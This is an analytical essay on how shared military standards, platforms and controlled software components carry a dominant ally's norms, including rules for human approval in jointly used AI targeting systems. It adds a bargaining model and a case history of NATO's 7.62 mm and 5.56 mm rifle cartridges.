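# How Shared Technical Standards Carry a Dominant Ally's Norms into Jointly Deployed AI

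## What standards, shared platforms and interoperability requirements are

Military allies share technical standards, equipment and software so that their forces can fight together. Most of what they share settles small practical matters, such as the width of a cartridge or the layout of a radio message, but some of it bears on who may decide to use force. Suppose two allies run the same AI targeting system, which sorts sensor data and recommends targets. One ally lets the system act against certain threats unless an officer stops it, and the other requires an officer to approve every strike. Each rule is an authority threshold, the condition under which a state allows a system to use force. When the same unknown aircraft appears on both allies' screens, one force may fire while the other waits. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a related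 concern among officers, that Australian commanders have ninety seconds to decide on AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed" but must answer for under Australian law. In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli writes that a mixed formation may contain autonomous weapons that would engage a contact under one state's rules and hold fire under another's.

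Whether one ally follows the other's rule depends a good deal on what they share. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, takes its definition of a standard from the international civil standards bodies. Its public guide *Standardization* (2022) defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised ...", which gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Such documents cover ammunition sizes, rail gauges and the words that troops use with each other.

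NATO member states commit to a standard only through a separate covering document, the standardization agreement (STANAG), in which they agree to implement the standard in whole or in part, with or without reservations. NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which suggest useful practice and carry no obligation. NATO's public list from November 2020 contained 969 standards and 1,054 covering documents (NATO, 2020).

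STANAGs exist to meet interoperability requirements, which set out what allied forces must be able to do together. Interoperability is the ability of different forces or systems to work together, exchange data and use each other's services. NATO divides it into technical, procedural and human dimensions, according to *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025). A French observer who cannot send a target's position to a Spanish gun battery in a usable form has a technical problem. If allies expect different people to authorize a strike, the problem is procedural, and they may block a proper strike or allow an improper one. Language and trust belong to the human dimension. NATO also grades interoperability from 0 to 3. At level 1, forces work in the same area but mostly stay out of each other's way; at level 3, they have common networks, procedures and language.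 Deni and colleagues add that a high level is sometimes unnecessary or even undesirable. This matters because each step up the scale leaves a state fewer decisions to make alone.

Allies can connect their forces through an interface or put them on a shared platform. Link 16, a data link from the 1990s, is an interface. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, explains that Link 16 carries only finished tracks, meaning objects that a radar system has already identified as aircraft or vehicles. Each ally's own equipment turns raw radar echoes into tracks and discards the rest as clutter. A shared platform is a single system, from one supplier, that several states use in place of separate systems joined by an interface. An example is the version of Palantir's Maven Smart System that NATO bought in 2025. On such a platform, one supplier's software sorts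 the data for everybody.

Any shared system may also have a controlled component, a part that one partner alone can issue, change or withdraw: a key, a code, a data file, an AI model. Often that partner is the dominant one, the ally that supplies most of the shared technology and could best do without the agreement. ECFR gives a current example in the Government Reference Architecture, American software for operating drones from many different makers. Its sponsors describe it as open source. The US Air Force nevertheless manages its integration, updates and distribution, and European manufacturers told ECFR that they cannot see the source code of substantial parts. (ECFR's interviews were with developers at two firms, so this is thin evidence about the software as a whole.)

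### How a NATO standard comes about

NATO (2022) sets out the procedure in directive AAP-03. The Estonian Defence Forces' instructions of March 2026, *NATO standardimisdokumentide menetlemise juhend Kaitseväes* (2026), still build on that edition.

A standard can begin with a summit decision or the alliance's defence planning, in which case the allies discuss only how to meet the requirement. It can also begin with a proposal from any interested party. A senior committee then asks the allies whether they see the need and have the people to do the work. If enough of them do, the committee issues a task that names a working group and a custodian, the person or body in charge of the draft.

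AAP-03 requires the working group to look first for a suitable standard from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, and then for a civil standards body willing to develop one jointly. Only after these steps may it write a new standard. Outside standards include the defence standards of individual states, although the directive prefers civil ones. An ally's good national standard, if already in service, can therefore become the alliance's standard without a competing draft. The committee also decides which ratifications it needs before publishing a standard, and may consider which allies contribute most to the capability in question. Neither provision mentions a dominant partner, but both could favour one.

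In the ratification stage that follows, each state studies the draft and gives one of six answers. It can ratify and implement on a schedule or ratify and implement at some later time, in either case with or without reservations, or it can decline to ratify or decline to take part. A reservation names the parts of the standard that the state does not intend to implement fully or at all. A ratification with reservations counts the same toward publication as one without. A refusal counts as an abstention unless the state also objects to publication, which stops the process. If the committee has the ratifications it wanted and nobody has objected, the NATO Standardization Office gives the allies ten more working days to object and publishes the standard if none does.

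Each state implements the standards itself. For a standard on procedures, it writes the content into its doctrine, courses and exercises. For a standard on equipment, it changes its technical specifications and purchasing. The state reports what it has done, and it may change its response to the standard at any time. Working groups review each document, along with any reservations, at least every five years.

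This procedure does not let NATO force a state to comply. The directive describes the agreement as voluntary, and the committees can only monitor states and "encourage" them. Osman Tasman, a former NATO adviser on land armaments, writes in *The NATO Ammunition Interchangeability Challenge in the Land Domain* (European Security & Defence, 2026) that each member decides how and when to implement even the standards it has ratified. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* likewise says that states follow their national priorities.

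The 155 mm artillery shell is the usual example. According to Militarnyi's *NATO urges common standards for artillery ammunition*, Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, said that 14 member states had reserved the right to deviate from the standard. He suspected a commercial motive and compared shell makers to printer companies that make their money on ink. The issue was still unresolved in July 2026, when NATO (2026) described a new multinational project to set the parameters for a fully interchangeable round.

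A reservation concerns how a state implements a standard, while a national caveat is a limit that a state places on what its own forces may do in a joint operation. For example, a state can ratify every relevant STANAG without reservation and still forbid its pilots to drop bombs during a joint operation.

### Technical choices, design preferences and norms

Much of what standards contain has no moral or political weight. The shape of a plug is a technical choice, because allies need the same shape but hardly care which. The same is true of the identification codes, message formats and power levels in the standard for electronic fuze setters, the devices that program a shell's fuze.

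Favoring long range over light weight is a design preference that reflects how one expects to fight, and an ally with another view has to accept heavier equipment. States care about these choices. Tasman reports that NATO cancelled its old standards for tank guns more than a decade ago because they were obsolete and, in the view of some countries, hindered innovation.

A norm is a rule or expectation about what may, must or must not be done. "No launch without a second state's consent" is a norm, whatever hardware enforces it. An ally that adopts a foreign launch rule can no longer do something its own government might order, whereas adopting a foreign plug only costs it money.

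The categories can overlap, though. Link 16 passes on only finished tracks because the computers of the 1990s could not have handled the raw data. That is a technical choice, but it still determines what evidence a commander sees. If the designers had wanted to keep allied officers from second-guessing each other's radars, the same format would have served a norm. How a feature is sorted depends on the conduct it permits or rules out, which is not always clear from the specification.

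### Four routes by which a norm can travel

Shared standards carry norms most visibly in the text of the specification. Oktenli proposes a shared standard under which any coalition system would stop in response to one common, tested procedure, whichever state it belonged to. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a protocol in which each state would register its rules in machine-readable form and software would compute a coalition floor from the most conservative tier of authority. Either document would state a norm explicitly. States can see such a norm in advance, and the STANAG procedure lets them debate it or enter a reservation.

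Controlled components give allies less warning. Major Eric Johnson, a US artillery officer who advised Ukrainian forces, reports in Modern War Institute's *Guns and Ammo* that the American fuze setters used by Ukrainian gunners would not set another NATO country's fuzes. Both items met the STANAG, but the setter's software had no entry for the allied fuze, and only the manufacturer could add one. Nobody seems to have intended this, and no norm was at stake, but a supplier with this control could also leave out a function deliberately.

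ECFR describes a deliberate restriction on the Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles that Britain and France gave Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside internationally recognised Russian territory, because the mission-planning software and data fell under American arms export rules and required Washington's approval. Reliance on that data therefore subjected a European weapon to a norm about where one may strike.

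Certification, or permission to connect, works by exclusion. NATO runs two regional test centres for rifle and machine-gun ammunition, one in the UK and one in the US. A cartridge design that passes every test in NATO's manual receives a design number and may carry the interchangeability symbol. States may skip the tests, but Tasman notes that the ammunition partnership at NATO's procurement agency buys standard small-arms ammunition only in qualified designs.

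Individual states can also control certification. NATO has no central qualification for artillery, and states often repeat tests that an ally has already done. Even where two allies' rounds are technically interchangeable, multinational battlegroups need national policies that make it legal to fire from a common stock, as NATO Review's *Turning standard ammunition into sharable ammunition* (2023) points out. Certification can therefore block a partner's norm as well as bring one in.

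An AI system's certification may not stay accurate for long. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which a national system joins a coalition's AI layer and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorization. As soon as it joins, the certified inventory is out of date, and so is the boundary that determined what each state was responsible for.

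Norms spread most slowly through shared vocabulary, doctrine and training. NATO's terminology database holds more than 10,000 definitions, and allied documents must use them. If, hypothetically, the agreed definition of "human approval" covered an officer who watches a list of targets and can object, staff officers from every member state would plan on that meaning. Courses and exercises then turn the agreed procedure into habit. NATO also uses its standards to evaluate units, so a unit that practises something else risks a poor result.

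### How to tell whether a norm has been carried

Two allies can behave alike without either having influenced the other. A shared system has carried a norm from one ally to the other if (1) the weaker ally would have chosen differently, (2) the system makes that other choice difficult or impossible, and (3) the constraint affects conduct and not only paperwork.

The two allies that share a targeting system might both require human approval of each strike. Suppose the smaller ally's law has required it for twenty years when that ally joins a platform, built by the larger one, that will not release a weapon until an officer approves. Officers cannot skip the approval, and they do approve each strike, so the conditions on cost and conduct are met. The condition on preference is not met, because the smaller ally would have done the same with its own software. The allies' practices have therefore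 converged, although this looks like influence.

If the smaller ally's law instead allowed its air defences to fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an officer, but the platform now made its crews wait, a norm would still have passed to the smaller ally, in this case a stricter one. The test applies whether the dominant partner's norms are stricter or looser than its allies'.

When a shared standard fails to constrain a state, the reason is usually that the state can depart from it without losing much or follows it only some of the time. The 14 states with reservations on the 155 mm standard presumably wanted something else, and they could depart from it without losing much, so it did not constrain them. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on AI systems that act by themselves.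 Such guidance is not tied to a shared system, so an agency that changed its mind would lose no equipment or access. AAP-03 suggests that states ask whether they apply a standard only in multinational operations and exercises. A state that does so has accepted the norm for only some weeks of the year.

Storm Shadow comes much closer to passing. Ukraine wanted to strike, the export rules left it no other way to use the missiles against those targets, and for a time it did not hit them. It is still unclear what London and Paris would have permitted on their own, since they could also have refused.

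Preference is the hardest of the conditions to establish. Reservations help because they record specifically where a state departs from the common text. But a state that ratifies without reservation may have agreed with the standard, or may have judged that the consequences of disagreeing would be too serious, and the record is the same either way. For norms that spread through training, the comparison has to use preferences from before the training began, because officers who learned a procedure as cadets may sincerely prefer it.

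## Why a shared standard tends to follow the dominant partner's choice

A state that ratifies a standard it dislikes has usually decided that a shared standard is worth more to it than a better one that nobody else follows. The political scientist Stephen Krasner described this bargain in his 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power*, which covers broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). States gain from common arrangements in these fields but disagree about which to adopt. Suppose two neighbours must divide a band of frequencies and both already own equipment for the lower half. Any division is better than transmitting on the same frequencies and interfering with each other's signals, but they cannot both have the lower half.

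The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements in which one party can gain only if another loses. When Krasner was writing, much of the research on international institutions concerned a different problem, in which states miss deals that would help everyone because they lack information or cannot monitor each other. A well-designed institution can solve that problem. Krasner argues that the disputes over communications were mostly about which point on the frontier to choose, and that relative power settled them.

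Before the 1970s, states allocated the radio spectrum with little conflict because they mainly wanted to avoid interference. New technologies then changed their interests and relative power, and they began to fight over the allocation. States never set up a common regime for international radio broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was very unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. "Stronger states have simply done what they pleased," Krasner writes. So a very strong ally does not always write the standard, because sometimes it has no use for one.

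Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states nearly always face both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, because they have to agree on terms and then keep each other to them. NATO's procedure has both phases. A working group negotiates the text, and then each state may or may not implement it. Fearon also argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can enforce an agreement more easily but have more reason to hold out for good terms. An ally is therefore likely to bargain harder over a calibre that its army will use for thirty years than over a message format due for replacement in five.

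### Merit, power and organisation

Engineers write most standards, but scholars disagree about whether technical merit or power better explains the results. The political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe compared the two explanations in *Setting International Standards* (2003) and tested them in a later chapter, *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010). The sociologists Loya and Boli argued for technical merit in 1999, saying that experts from any country share a scientific method and will agree on the best solution to a clearly defined problem. Scholars who emphasise power, such as Krasner, expect the benefits to go mainly to the stronger states.

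Büthe and Mattli studied the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two civil bodies that together produce about 80 percent of international product standards. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed standards managers in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK, and received 1,385 responses. Among European respondents, 93 percent agreed that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, compared with 52 percent of Americans. New international proposals also departed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms'. If experts simply found the best solution, neither side should do systematically worse. State power would not predict the difference either, because the United States and Europe had similar economic weight.

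Büthe and Mattli attribute the difference to how standards bodies are organised. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes news to its firms and settles on a single national position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies, which share such news only with their own members. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which a firm can influence the text, 83 percent of European firms typically knew about a standard that would affect them, compared with fewer than 70 percent of American firms. Learning about a standard early matters because ISO and IEC settle its scope early and do not reopen a finished stage unless the members reject the draft outright.

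Büthe and Mattli's 2011 book *New Global Rulers* extends their work to accounting standards, where the Americans are better organised and usually prevail. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), they write that influence in standard-setting bodies is "not a function of the economic power of states".

That conclusion is too strong for military alliances. The survey compared two sides that Büthe and Mattli describe as evenly matched, so it could hardly show what happens when one party is far stronger than the rest. The respondents were private firms, which rarely asked their governments for help, whereas NATO's members are governments. The finding about timing probably does apply to alliances. Working groups under AAP-03 must consider existing standards first, so an ally that brings a finished national design has in effect arrived before the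 others. The finding also helps explain why small but well-organised states sometimes lead the writing of a standard.

### Network power

Power can also act on an ally after the text is finished, without anyone using it deliberately. David Singh Grewal, a legal and political theorist, calls this network power. He developed the idea in *Network power and global standardization* (2005), about the dispute over a proposed international investment treaty, and explained it more fully in a talk on his book, *Network Power* (2008). He argues that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, and that this growth can gradually eliminate the alternatives people might have chosen.

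Grewal's main example is English. People learn it because many others speak it, which he calls an extrinsic reason, and hardly ever for intrinsic reasons, meaning the qualities of the language itself. Each learner chooses freely, but each choice makes other languages slightly less useful for international work. Network power is therefore compatible with consent, and Grewal uses this to explain why people eagerly join global networks and also resent them. A 2009 review of *Network Power* in *Ethics & International Affairs* paraphrases him as saying that people take part "by choice but not necessarily voluntarily".

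A small air force could have the same experience with a data link it shares with three neighbours. When one neighbour moves to the larger network, the old link still works but reaches fewer aircraft. After the second neighbour leaves, the small air force leaves too, with good reason, although nobody asked which link it thought the alliance should have. Grewal's remedy is for users to decide together and in advance, because switching one at a time may destroy an option that most of them wanted to keep.

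Grewal also points out that whoever controls a dominant standard has great power, whether or not they intended to. His example is Microsoft, whose word processor became the usual choice for exchanging documents. English has no comparable owner, and he expects it would remain the world's common language even if the United States disappeared, since non-native speakers increasingly teach it to each other.

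### A worked example

The allies and numbers in this example are invented. A and B are negotiating a standard with many clauses, and they disagree on all of them. The share of clauses that follow A's preference is p. Each ally gets 2 from having a common text and up to 2 more in proportion to the share of clauses that go its way, so A's payoff is 2 + 2p and B's is 4 − 2p.

In 1950, John Nash proposed a way to predict the result of a negotiation. Each party's gain is its payoff from the deal minus its payoff without one, and the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show how this solution can arise from bargaining between two rational parties. The parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse. As that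 risk shrinks toward zero, the deal they reach approaches Nash's.

If both allies get 0 without agreement, the product of their payoffs is (2 + 2p)(4 − 2p), which is largest at p = 0.5, so they split the clauses evenly and get 3 each.

Now suppose A already has its own system and gets 1 from it without any agreement, while B still gets 0. A's gain falls to 1 + 2p, and the product (1 + 2p)(4 − 2p) is largest at p = 0.75. If A gets 2 without an agreement, the product is 2p(4 − 2p), which is largest at p = 1, so every clause is A's.

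| A gets without agreement | B gets without agreement | p | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

B signs willingly every time. Even in the third row, where the text is entirely A's, B gets 2, which is better than 0. A gets its text without making a threat because it needs the agreement less than B does.

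The last row shows that if B has a modest system of its own, worth 1, it wins back a quarter of the clauses, even if it retires that system right after signing. If A got more than 4 alone, it would do better without B than with a common text it had written itself, so there would be no standard. This resembles Krasner's broadcasting case, although the states in that case also disagreed about principles.

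The effect of A's payoff "alone" depends on when A can get it. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between what a party receives during the talks and what it could get by leaving them for good. The figures in the table assume that A receives its 1 or 2 during the talks. If A could get 2 only by leaving, p would stay at 0.5, because A would then be getting 3 from the deal and B would know that A would not give up 3 for 2. An ally whose own system is already in service receives its payoff during the talks, since it can fight with that system while the committee meets, but an ally with only a plan for a system does not.

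Urgency can have the same effect as a weak alternative. Suppose neither ally gets anything during the talks, but a deal loses value twice as fast for B as for A, perhaps because B borders the enemy. In the limit of very rapid offers, A gets two thirds of the 6 points, or 4, and p is again 1.

The model is a poor guide to any particular NATO standard. It has two parties, and NATO has 32 members. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player version in which any division can be the outcome if the players are patient enough. Real allies are also unsure how badly the others need a deal, so they can bluff, as Fearon stresses. Finally, p measures the text that B signs, which may differ from what B's forces do. An ally that loses the negotiation can still enter reservations or implement the standard slowly, as many have with the 155 mm shell.

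### The argument and the objections to it

Put together, the theory gives an argument with five premises:

1. Each ally does better with a common standard than with none.
2. The allies would choose different texts, and some of the clauses in dispute concern conduct.
3. One ally can manage without an agreement more easily than the others.
4. That ally therefore gets more of the clauses it wants, even though everyone signs voluntarily.
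5. As more allies adopt the standard, the alternatives lose value, so refusing the next version costs more.

If these premises hold, a voluntary standard can be unequal and can carry the dominant partner's norms to allies that would have chosen different ones. Each premise can fail, and the second fails for many standards because they don't address conduct.

Partners may adopt the dominant ally's design because it is better. The ally with the largest budget can usually afford the most testing, and if its partners would have picked the same design anyway, it has imposed nothing on them. Grewal's distinction suggests asking whether the others would want the design if nobody else used it. Technical arguments sometimes conceal an interest, however. Büthe and Mattli recount how a Japanese product safety association, at the request of domestic ski makers, adopted a standard in 1986 that no foreign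 ski met, claiming that Japanese snow was different. Foreign makers had no seat on the committee, and the selling season was nearly over by the time their governments forced the association to withdraw the standard. Allies also had to weigh merit against interest when they chose a common rifle cartridge.

The argument from merit holds up well for interfaces, because an ally can compare one connector or message format with another. It is weaker for a whole platform, which combines hundreds of choices in one purchase. An ally may correctly judge that a targeting platform merges sensor data better than any rival. But the ally also acquires the platform's rule on whether the software waits for an officer before it releases a weapon, and better sensor merging is no evidence that this rule is right.

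The allies' consent to a shared standard is real, as Grewal would agree. In the worked example, B gains 2 by signing A's text. But B consented to having that standard rather than none, without being offered a free choice among texts.

With an interface, B can also reconsider, because it keeps its own radars and launchers and NATO lets a state change its response to a standard at any time. With a platform, B may retire the system that the platform replaces. Suppose that A's own system is worth 2 and B's is worth 1 when they first negotiate, so that p is 0.75. If B then scraps its system, it has nothing to fall back on when the allies revise the text some years later, and p rises to 1. B consents both times, but its first consent weakens its position in the second negotiation.

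Consensus rules are a more formal protection. ISO and IEC give each member country one vote in the final stages, and in NATO a single state can block publication. But the worked example already includes a veto, since no text passes unless B signs it. That veto guarantees only that B will not end up worse off than it would be without an agreement.

A strong state can also weaken a veto by showing that it can proceed without the others. Erik Voeten's game-theoretic article *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* analyzes bargaining in a body where several states hold vetoes. He finds that a superpower able to act outside that body, alone or with an ally, can secure agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed.

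Consensus in the civil bodies also requires less agreement than the word suggests. According to Büthe and Mattli, ISO and IEC define it as the absence of sustained opposition, and opposition counts only if a member gives technical reasons for it. Committees have overruled objections that lacked them. A state that objected to a clause because its own law forbids the conduct in question could be overruled because its reason was not technical. NATO's procedure accommodates such objections better, since a state may enter a reservation on any part of the text.

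Vetoes matter even less for platforms, which a government or an alliance can buy under an ordinary contract. NATO bought MSS NATO, its version of Palantir's targeting software, this way. The allies can argue about the purchase and its terms, but the supplier does not have to submit each feature for ratification, where one state could block it.

The strongest objection is that interface standards leave each ally free to behave as it likes on its own side of the connection. Büthe and Mattli describe the great fire of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, when fire companies came from as far away as New York but mostly stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. A common coupling would have let them help, but it would not have determined which street they saved first or when they pulled their men out. Most military interfaces are similar, so allies that share only interfaces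 can have very different rules on the use of force. Link 16, the NATO data link, is a partial exception, because its format limits what one ally can see of another's evidence.

A shared platform may have no such private side. The same software sorts the data, ranks the targets and determines what an officer has to approve, so a rule built into it applies to every user. A supplier can avoid this by letting each state set its own authority threshold. The objection then regains much of its strength, if the state can make and keep the setting without the supplier's permission. If the dominant partner controls the setting, or the updates that could reset it, the smaller ally has this freedom only as long as its partner allows it.

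## How NATO chose its rifle cartridges, 1949 to 1980

It is usually hard to establish what a weaker ally would have chosen for itself. It is easier for NATO's first rifle cartridge because Britain announced its own choice in 1951, accepted the American one two years later, and debated the reasons in Parliament.

### Two ideas of what a rifle is for

British infantry finished the Second World War with the Lee-Enfield, a bolt-action rifle that fired a powerful bullet of .303-inch calibre (diameter). By then the German army had introduced the assault rifle, which used a cartridge midway in power between a rifle's and a pistol's. *How Churchill Paved the Way for NATO's Standard Ammunition* (Moss, 2016) explains that the weaker cartridge reduced recoil, so a soldier could control the weapon on automatic fire, which continues for as long as he holds the trigger. The cartridge was accurate to about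 400 metres, which covered most of the war's infantry fighting.

Britain wanted a weapon like this. Its Ministry of Supply set up an Ideal Calibre Panel in late 1945, which experimented mainly with bullets between .250 and .270 inch and reported in March 1947, according to History of War's *The EM-2 (Rifle No. 9, Mk 1)*. The new round had about half the recoil of the .303. The firearms writer Marsh Gelbart says its designers widened the bullet from .270 to .276 inch to move it slightly closer to American thinking, and renamed it the .280. The rifle they built for it, the EM-2, was short and light. At a British Army demonstration in 1951, it fired 84 aimed shots in a minute, against 43 from the American M1 Garand and 27 from the Lee-Enfield.

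The US Army wanted a lighter rifle that was at least as powerful as the old one. Better powder allowed its T65 cartridge to fire a .30-inch bullet from a shorter version of the wartime .30-06 case. *The M14* (1952), an article in the National Rifle Association's magazine, American Rifleman, quotes the Army as demanding wounding power, penetration and ballistics "at least equal to that in use today".

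| Cartridge | Bullet weight (grains) | Muzzle velocity (feet per second) | Muzzle energy (foot-pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30-06 | 150 | 2,910 | 2,820 |
| T65, early version | 147 | 2,750 | 2,468 |
| .280 with lead core | 140 | 2,530 | about 1,990 |
| .280 with steel core | 140 | 2,300 | about 1,645 |

The American rows come from American Rifleman's *7.62 NATO And .308 Win* (2022). The British weights and velocities come from the 1952 article, and the energies are calculated from them. Moss puts the T65's energy 40 percent above the .280's, but in this table it is either 24 or 50 percent higher, depending on the British bullet.

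In 1950 the US Army spent six months comparing the British EM-2, a Belgian rifle from Fabrique Nationale (FN) that also fired the .280 cartridge, and the American T25, which fired the T65. The Firearm Blog, which summarises the official report, considers the trials very fair. The .280 bullet kept its speed better in flight, while the T65 had more range and was more accurate at long distances. Forgotten Weapons' *Earle Harvey's T25 Replacement for the Garand* notes that the T25 had to use a poor batch of ammunition. The test board thought the .280 the most promising basis for further work, but American ordnance officers insisted on a full-power .30-inch round. Each country's press supported its own side. In Britain, The Spectator's *Rival Rifles* (1951) reported that the American tests had shown the .280 to be superior, while in the US, Time reported that American experts called the British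 gun a "pipsqueak" weapon.

The Americans objected to the .280's trajectory at long range and its performance against steel. American Rifleman estimated that a steel-cored .280 bullet aimed at a man 700 yards away would pass over the head of a six-foot soldier for 400 of those yards. The lead-cored bullet flew flatter but splattered against quarter-inch armour plate. Both objections are fair if infantrymen shoot at 700 yards or at vehicles. But Brigadier Otho Prior-Palmer, a Conservative MP speaking for the government that had given up the .280, told the Commons in 1954 that troops needed something to kill a man quickly at 30 to 50 yards in a haze of smoke.

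### Britain chooses and then gives way

For a short time the allies seemed close to agreement. Antony Head, by then war secretary, said in the same debate that the United States had at one stage accepted the .280 and later gone back on it (Hansard, the official parliamentary record, 1954). The next day he read out a War Office signal of 19 January 1951, which gave the British object as still "complete standardisation on FN and .280" (Hansard, 1954). The War Office, at least, was ready to give up Britain's own rifle for the Belgian FN if it could have the .280 cartridge, though Labour's former ministers replied that they had never approved this. In the signal, the War Office also turned down an American proposal that Britain adopt the Garand in the meantime, because the economy could not withstand two changes of production so close together.

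On 25 April 1951 the Labour defence minister, Emanuel Shinwell, announced that Britain would adopt the .280 regardless. He said that NATO's Standing Group, a committee of American, British and French officers, had called the rifle "militarily acceptable", but that he knew of no other ally that had decided to follow (Hansard, 1951). In June Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, objected that re-equipping would take about ten years, during which the army would be isolated and have two kinds of rifle (Hansard, 1951).

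Canada might have ended that isolation, and it had factories that enemy bombers could not easily reach. Nathan S writes in *Winston Churchill's Role in The Standard NATO Ammo* that Canada had agreed to adopt the .280 if the United States did too. Shinwell recalled that the Canadian defence minister did not mind which calibre the allies chose, provided Canada could manufacture it. Churchill was sure that Canada would never have taken a different round from its neighbour's, and by June 1951 it had decided to adopt the American weapon.

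Churchill became prime minister again in October 1951, and in November he tried both rifles in the rain near Chequers, his official country house. He hit the target with nine of 20 shots from the EM-2. After 11 rounds from the T25 he "did not wish to fire the damn thing any more", according to an officer who was there. He told the EM-2's supporters that he did not dispute their technical conclusions, but he wanted an "Atlantic pool of weapons" for wartime and would not go ahead with the .280 alone.

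Churchill took the question to President Truman in January 1952. The U.S. State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of the Second Formal Meeting* (1952) show that the trials now mattered little. Frank Pace, the US Army secretary, said that the experts had explored every technical problem and had no way of deciding between the weapons. He then argued against a new calibre because the United States was mass-producing the Garand, its machine guns used the same bullet, and retooling would require a tremendous investment. Churchill asked how two countries could share ammunition if their rifles had different bores. General John Hull answered that "of course the English would have to change". Churchill put the number of rifles at twelve million for the United States and two and a half million for Britain.

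Field Marshal William Slim, the head of the British Army, gave the best argument against following the Americans. He said that if Britain built its armament around the T65, it would probably find in ten to fifteen years that the Americans had developed something better and that British weapons were obsolete. The two governments agreed to keep their existing rifles for the time being. In February Churchill told the Commons that he saw "no prospect" of converting the Americans (Hansard, 1952).

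He later denied that Washington had pressured him, and the minutes contain no threat. The bargaining model would not predict one from an ally with that many rifles in stock. In July 1951, the Conservative MP Alfred Bossom had asked why those with the greater production should adapt to those with less (Hansard, 1951).

### A common cartridge without a common rifle

Britain, Belgium and Canada tried once more, and by February 1953 they were developing a .280 bullet in the American case, according to Hansard (1953), so that any ally's rifle could fire the chosen round with a change of barrel. NATO chose the .30-inch (7.62 mm) bullet that September, and the cartridge is called the 7.62 mm NATO.

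Britain could have kept the EM-2, which engineers had already adapted to fire the NATO cartridge. The government chose the FN instead, and Labour forced a debate in February 1954. Its spokesman, Woodrow Wyatt, said that the EM-2 was six inches shorter and three quarters of a pound lighter, and that nobody had run a competitive trial of the two rifles since 1951. Head replied that in 1951 a technical board had preferred the FN and the users had split three to three. Since the rifles were so closely matched, he wanted the one that Canada was likely to make. The government won by 266 votes to 232.

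Labour MPs also asked whether the Americans would adopt the FN, and ministers could not say that they would. The US Army tested it, but the firearms writer Frank Iannamico reports that many of those involved thought the Army was doing so only to appease its allies. In 1957 it adopted an American rifle, the M14. Belgium, Australia, Canada and others adopted the FN, but the British made theirs to drawings in inches, and Wyatt complained that some parts would no longer fit the Belgian original. Britain had given up its cartridge and then its rifle for the sake of standardisation, but it now shared only ammunition with the US Army.

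### What the cartridge did to the rifles

The T65 reflected a particular idea of infantry combat. Thomas McNaugher of the research organisation RAND wrote, in a study quoted in RallyPoint's *M-16*, that the M14 rested on the premise that "the fire of the marksman" mattered most in combat. A marksman can tolerate heavy recoil because he takes one careful shot at a time, but in automatic fire it pushes the muzzle off the target.

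Every army that adopted the cartridge had this problem. The M14 was virtually uncontrollable on automatic, according to American Rifleman, and the recoil of the Belgian FN and the German G3 was violent too. Both FN and the US government's Springfield Armory later fitted locks that kept the rifles on single shots. Britain's version of the FN, the L1A1, entered service in 1957 with no automatic setting. Its stiff recoil still slowed a soldier's second shot, as Jack Dutschke notes in a history of the weapon. Brigadier Gordon, one of the officers who had pleaded for the EM-2 at Chequers, had wanted every soldier to fire quickly and accurately to make up for the Soviet Union's greater numbers, but British infantry were much less able to do this with the L1A1.

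### The change to 5.56 mm

The M14 did badly in Vietnam. It was heavy, its 22-inch barrel was awkward in jungle, and the fighting was often at short range against many targets. In 1964 the United States adopted the M16, which fired a much smaller 5.56 mm cartridge with little recoil. Slim had warned of this twelve years earlier and had correctly estimated that it would take ten to fifteen years. The new round was smaller than the .280, which American officers had rejected as too weak.

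The United States did not need NATO's consent to rearm, and its allies were left with a rifle cartridge that the Americans had sponsored but had given up for most of their own infantry. The allies kept it for well over a decade. In the 1970s NATO began looking for a second calibre and held trials from 1977 to 1980. Belgium and the United States entered improved 5.56 mm rounds, Britain a 4.85 mm round and West Germany a 4.7 mm round without a case, according to Army Technology. The testers also tried six prototype rifles, but the allies could not agree on any of them, and according to a later briefing to the NDIA, an American defence industry association, there is no NATO rifle.

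NATO chose 5.56 mm and based the standard on the Belgian SS109 round from FN. In a written answer in Hansard (1981), a British minister attributed the decision to a very extensive programme of tests. The tests may well have favoured 5.56 mm, but the alliance's largest army had also been using that calibre since the 1960s, and Britain had again entered its own calibre and lost. Belgium did better by working within the American calibre. Its bullet penetrated more than the one the Americans were using. In September 1980 the US Army also picked FN's Minimi machine gun over two American models for further tests (*Belgian machine gun passes a test for US use*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1980).

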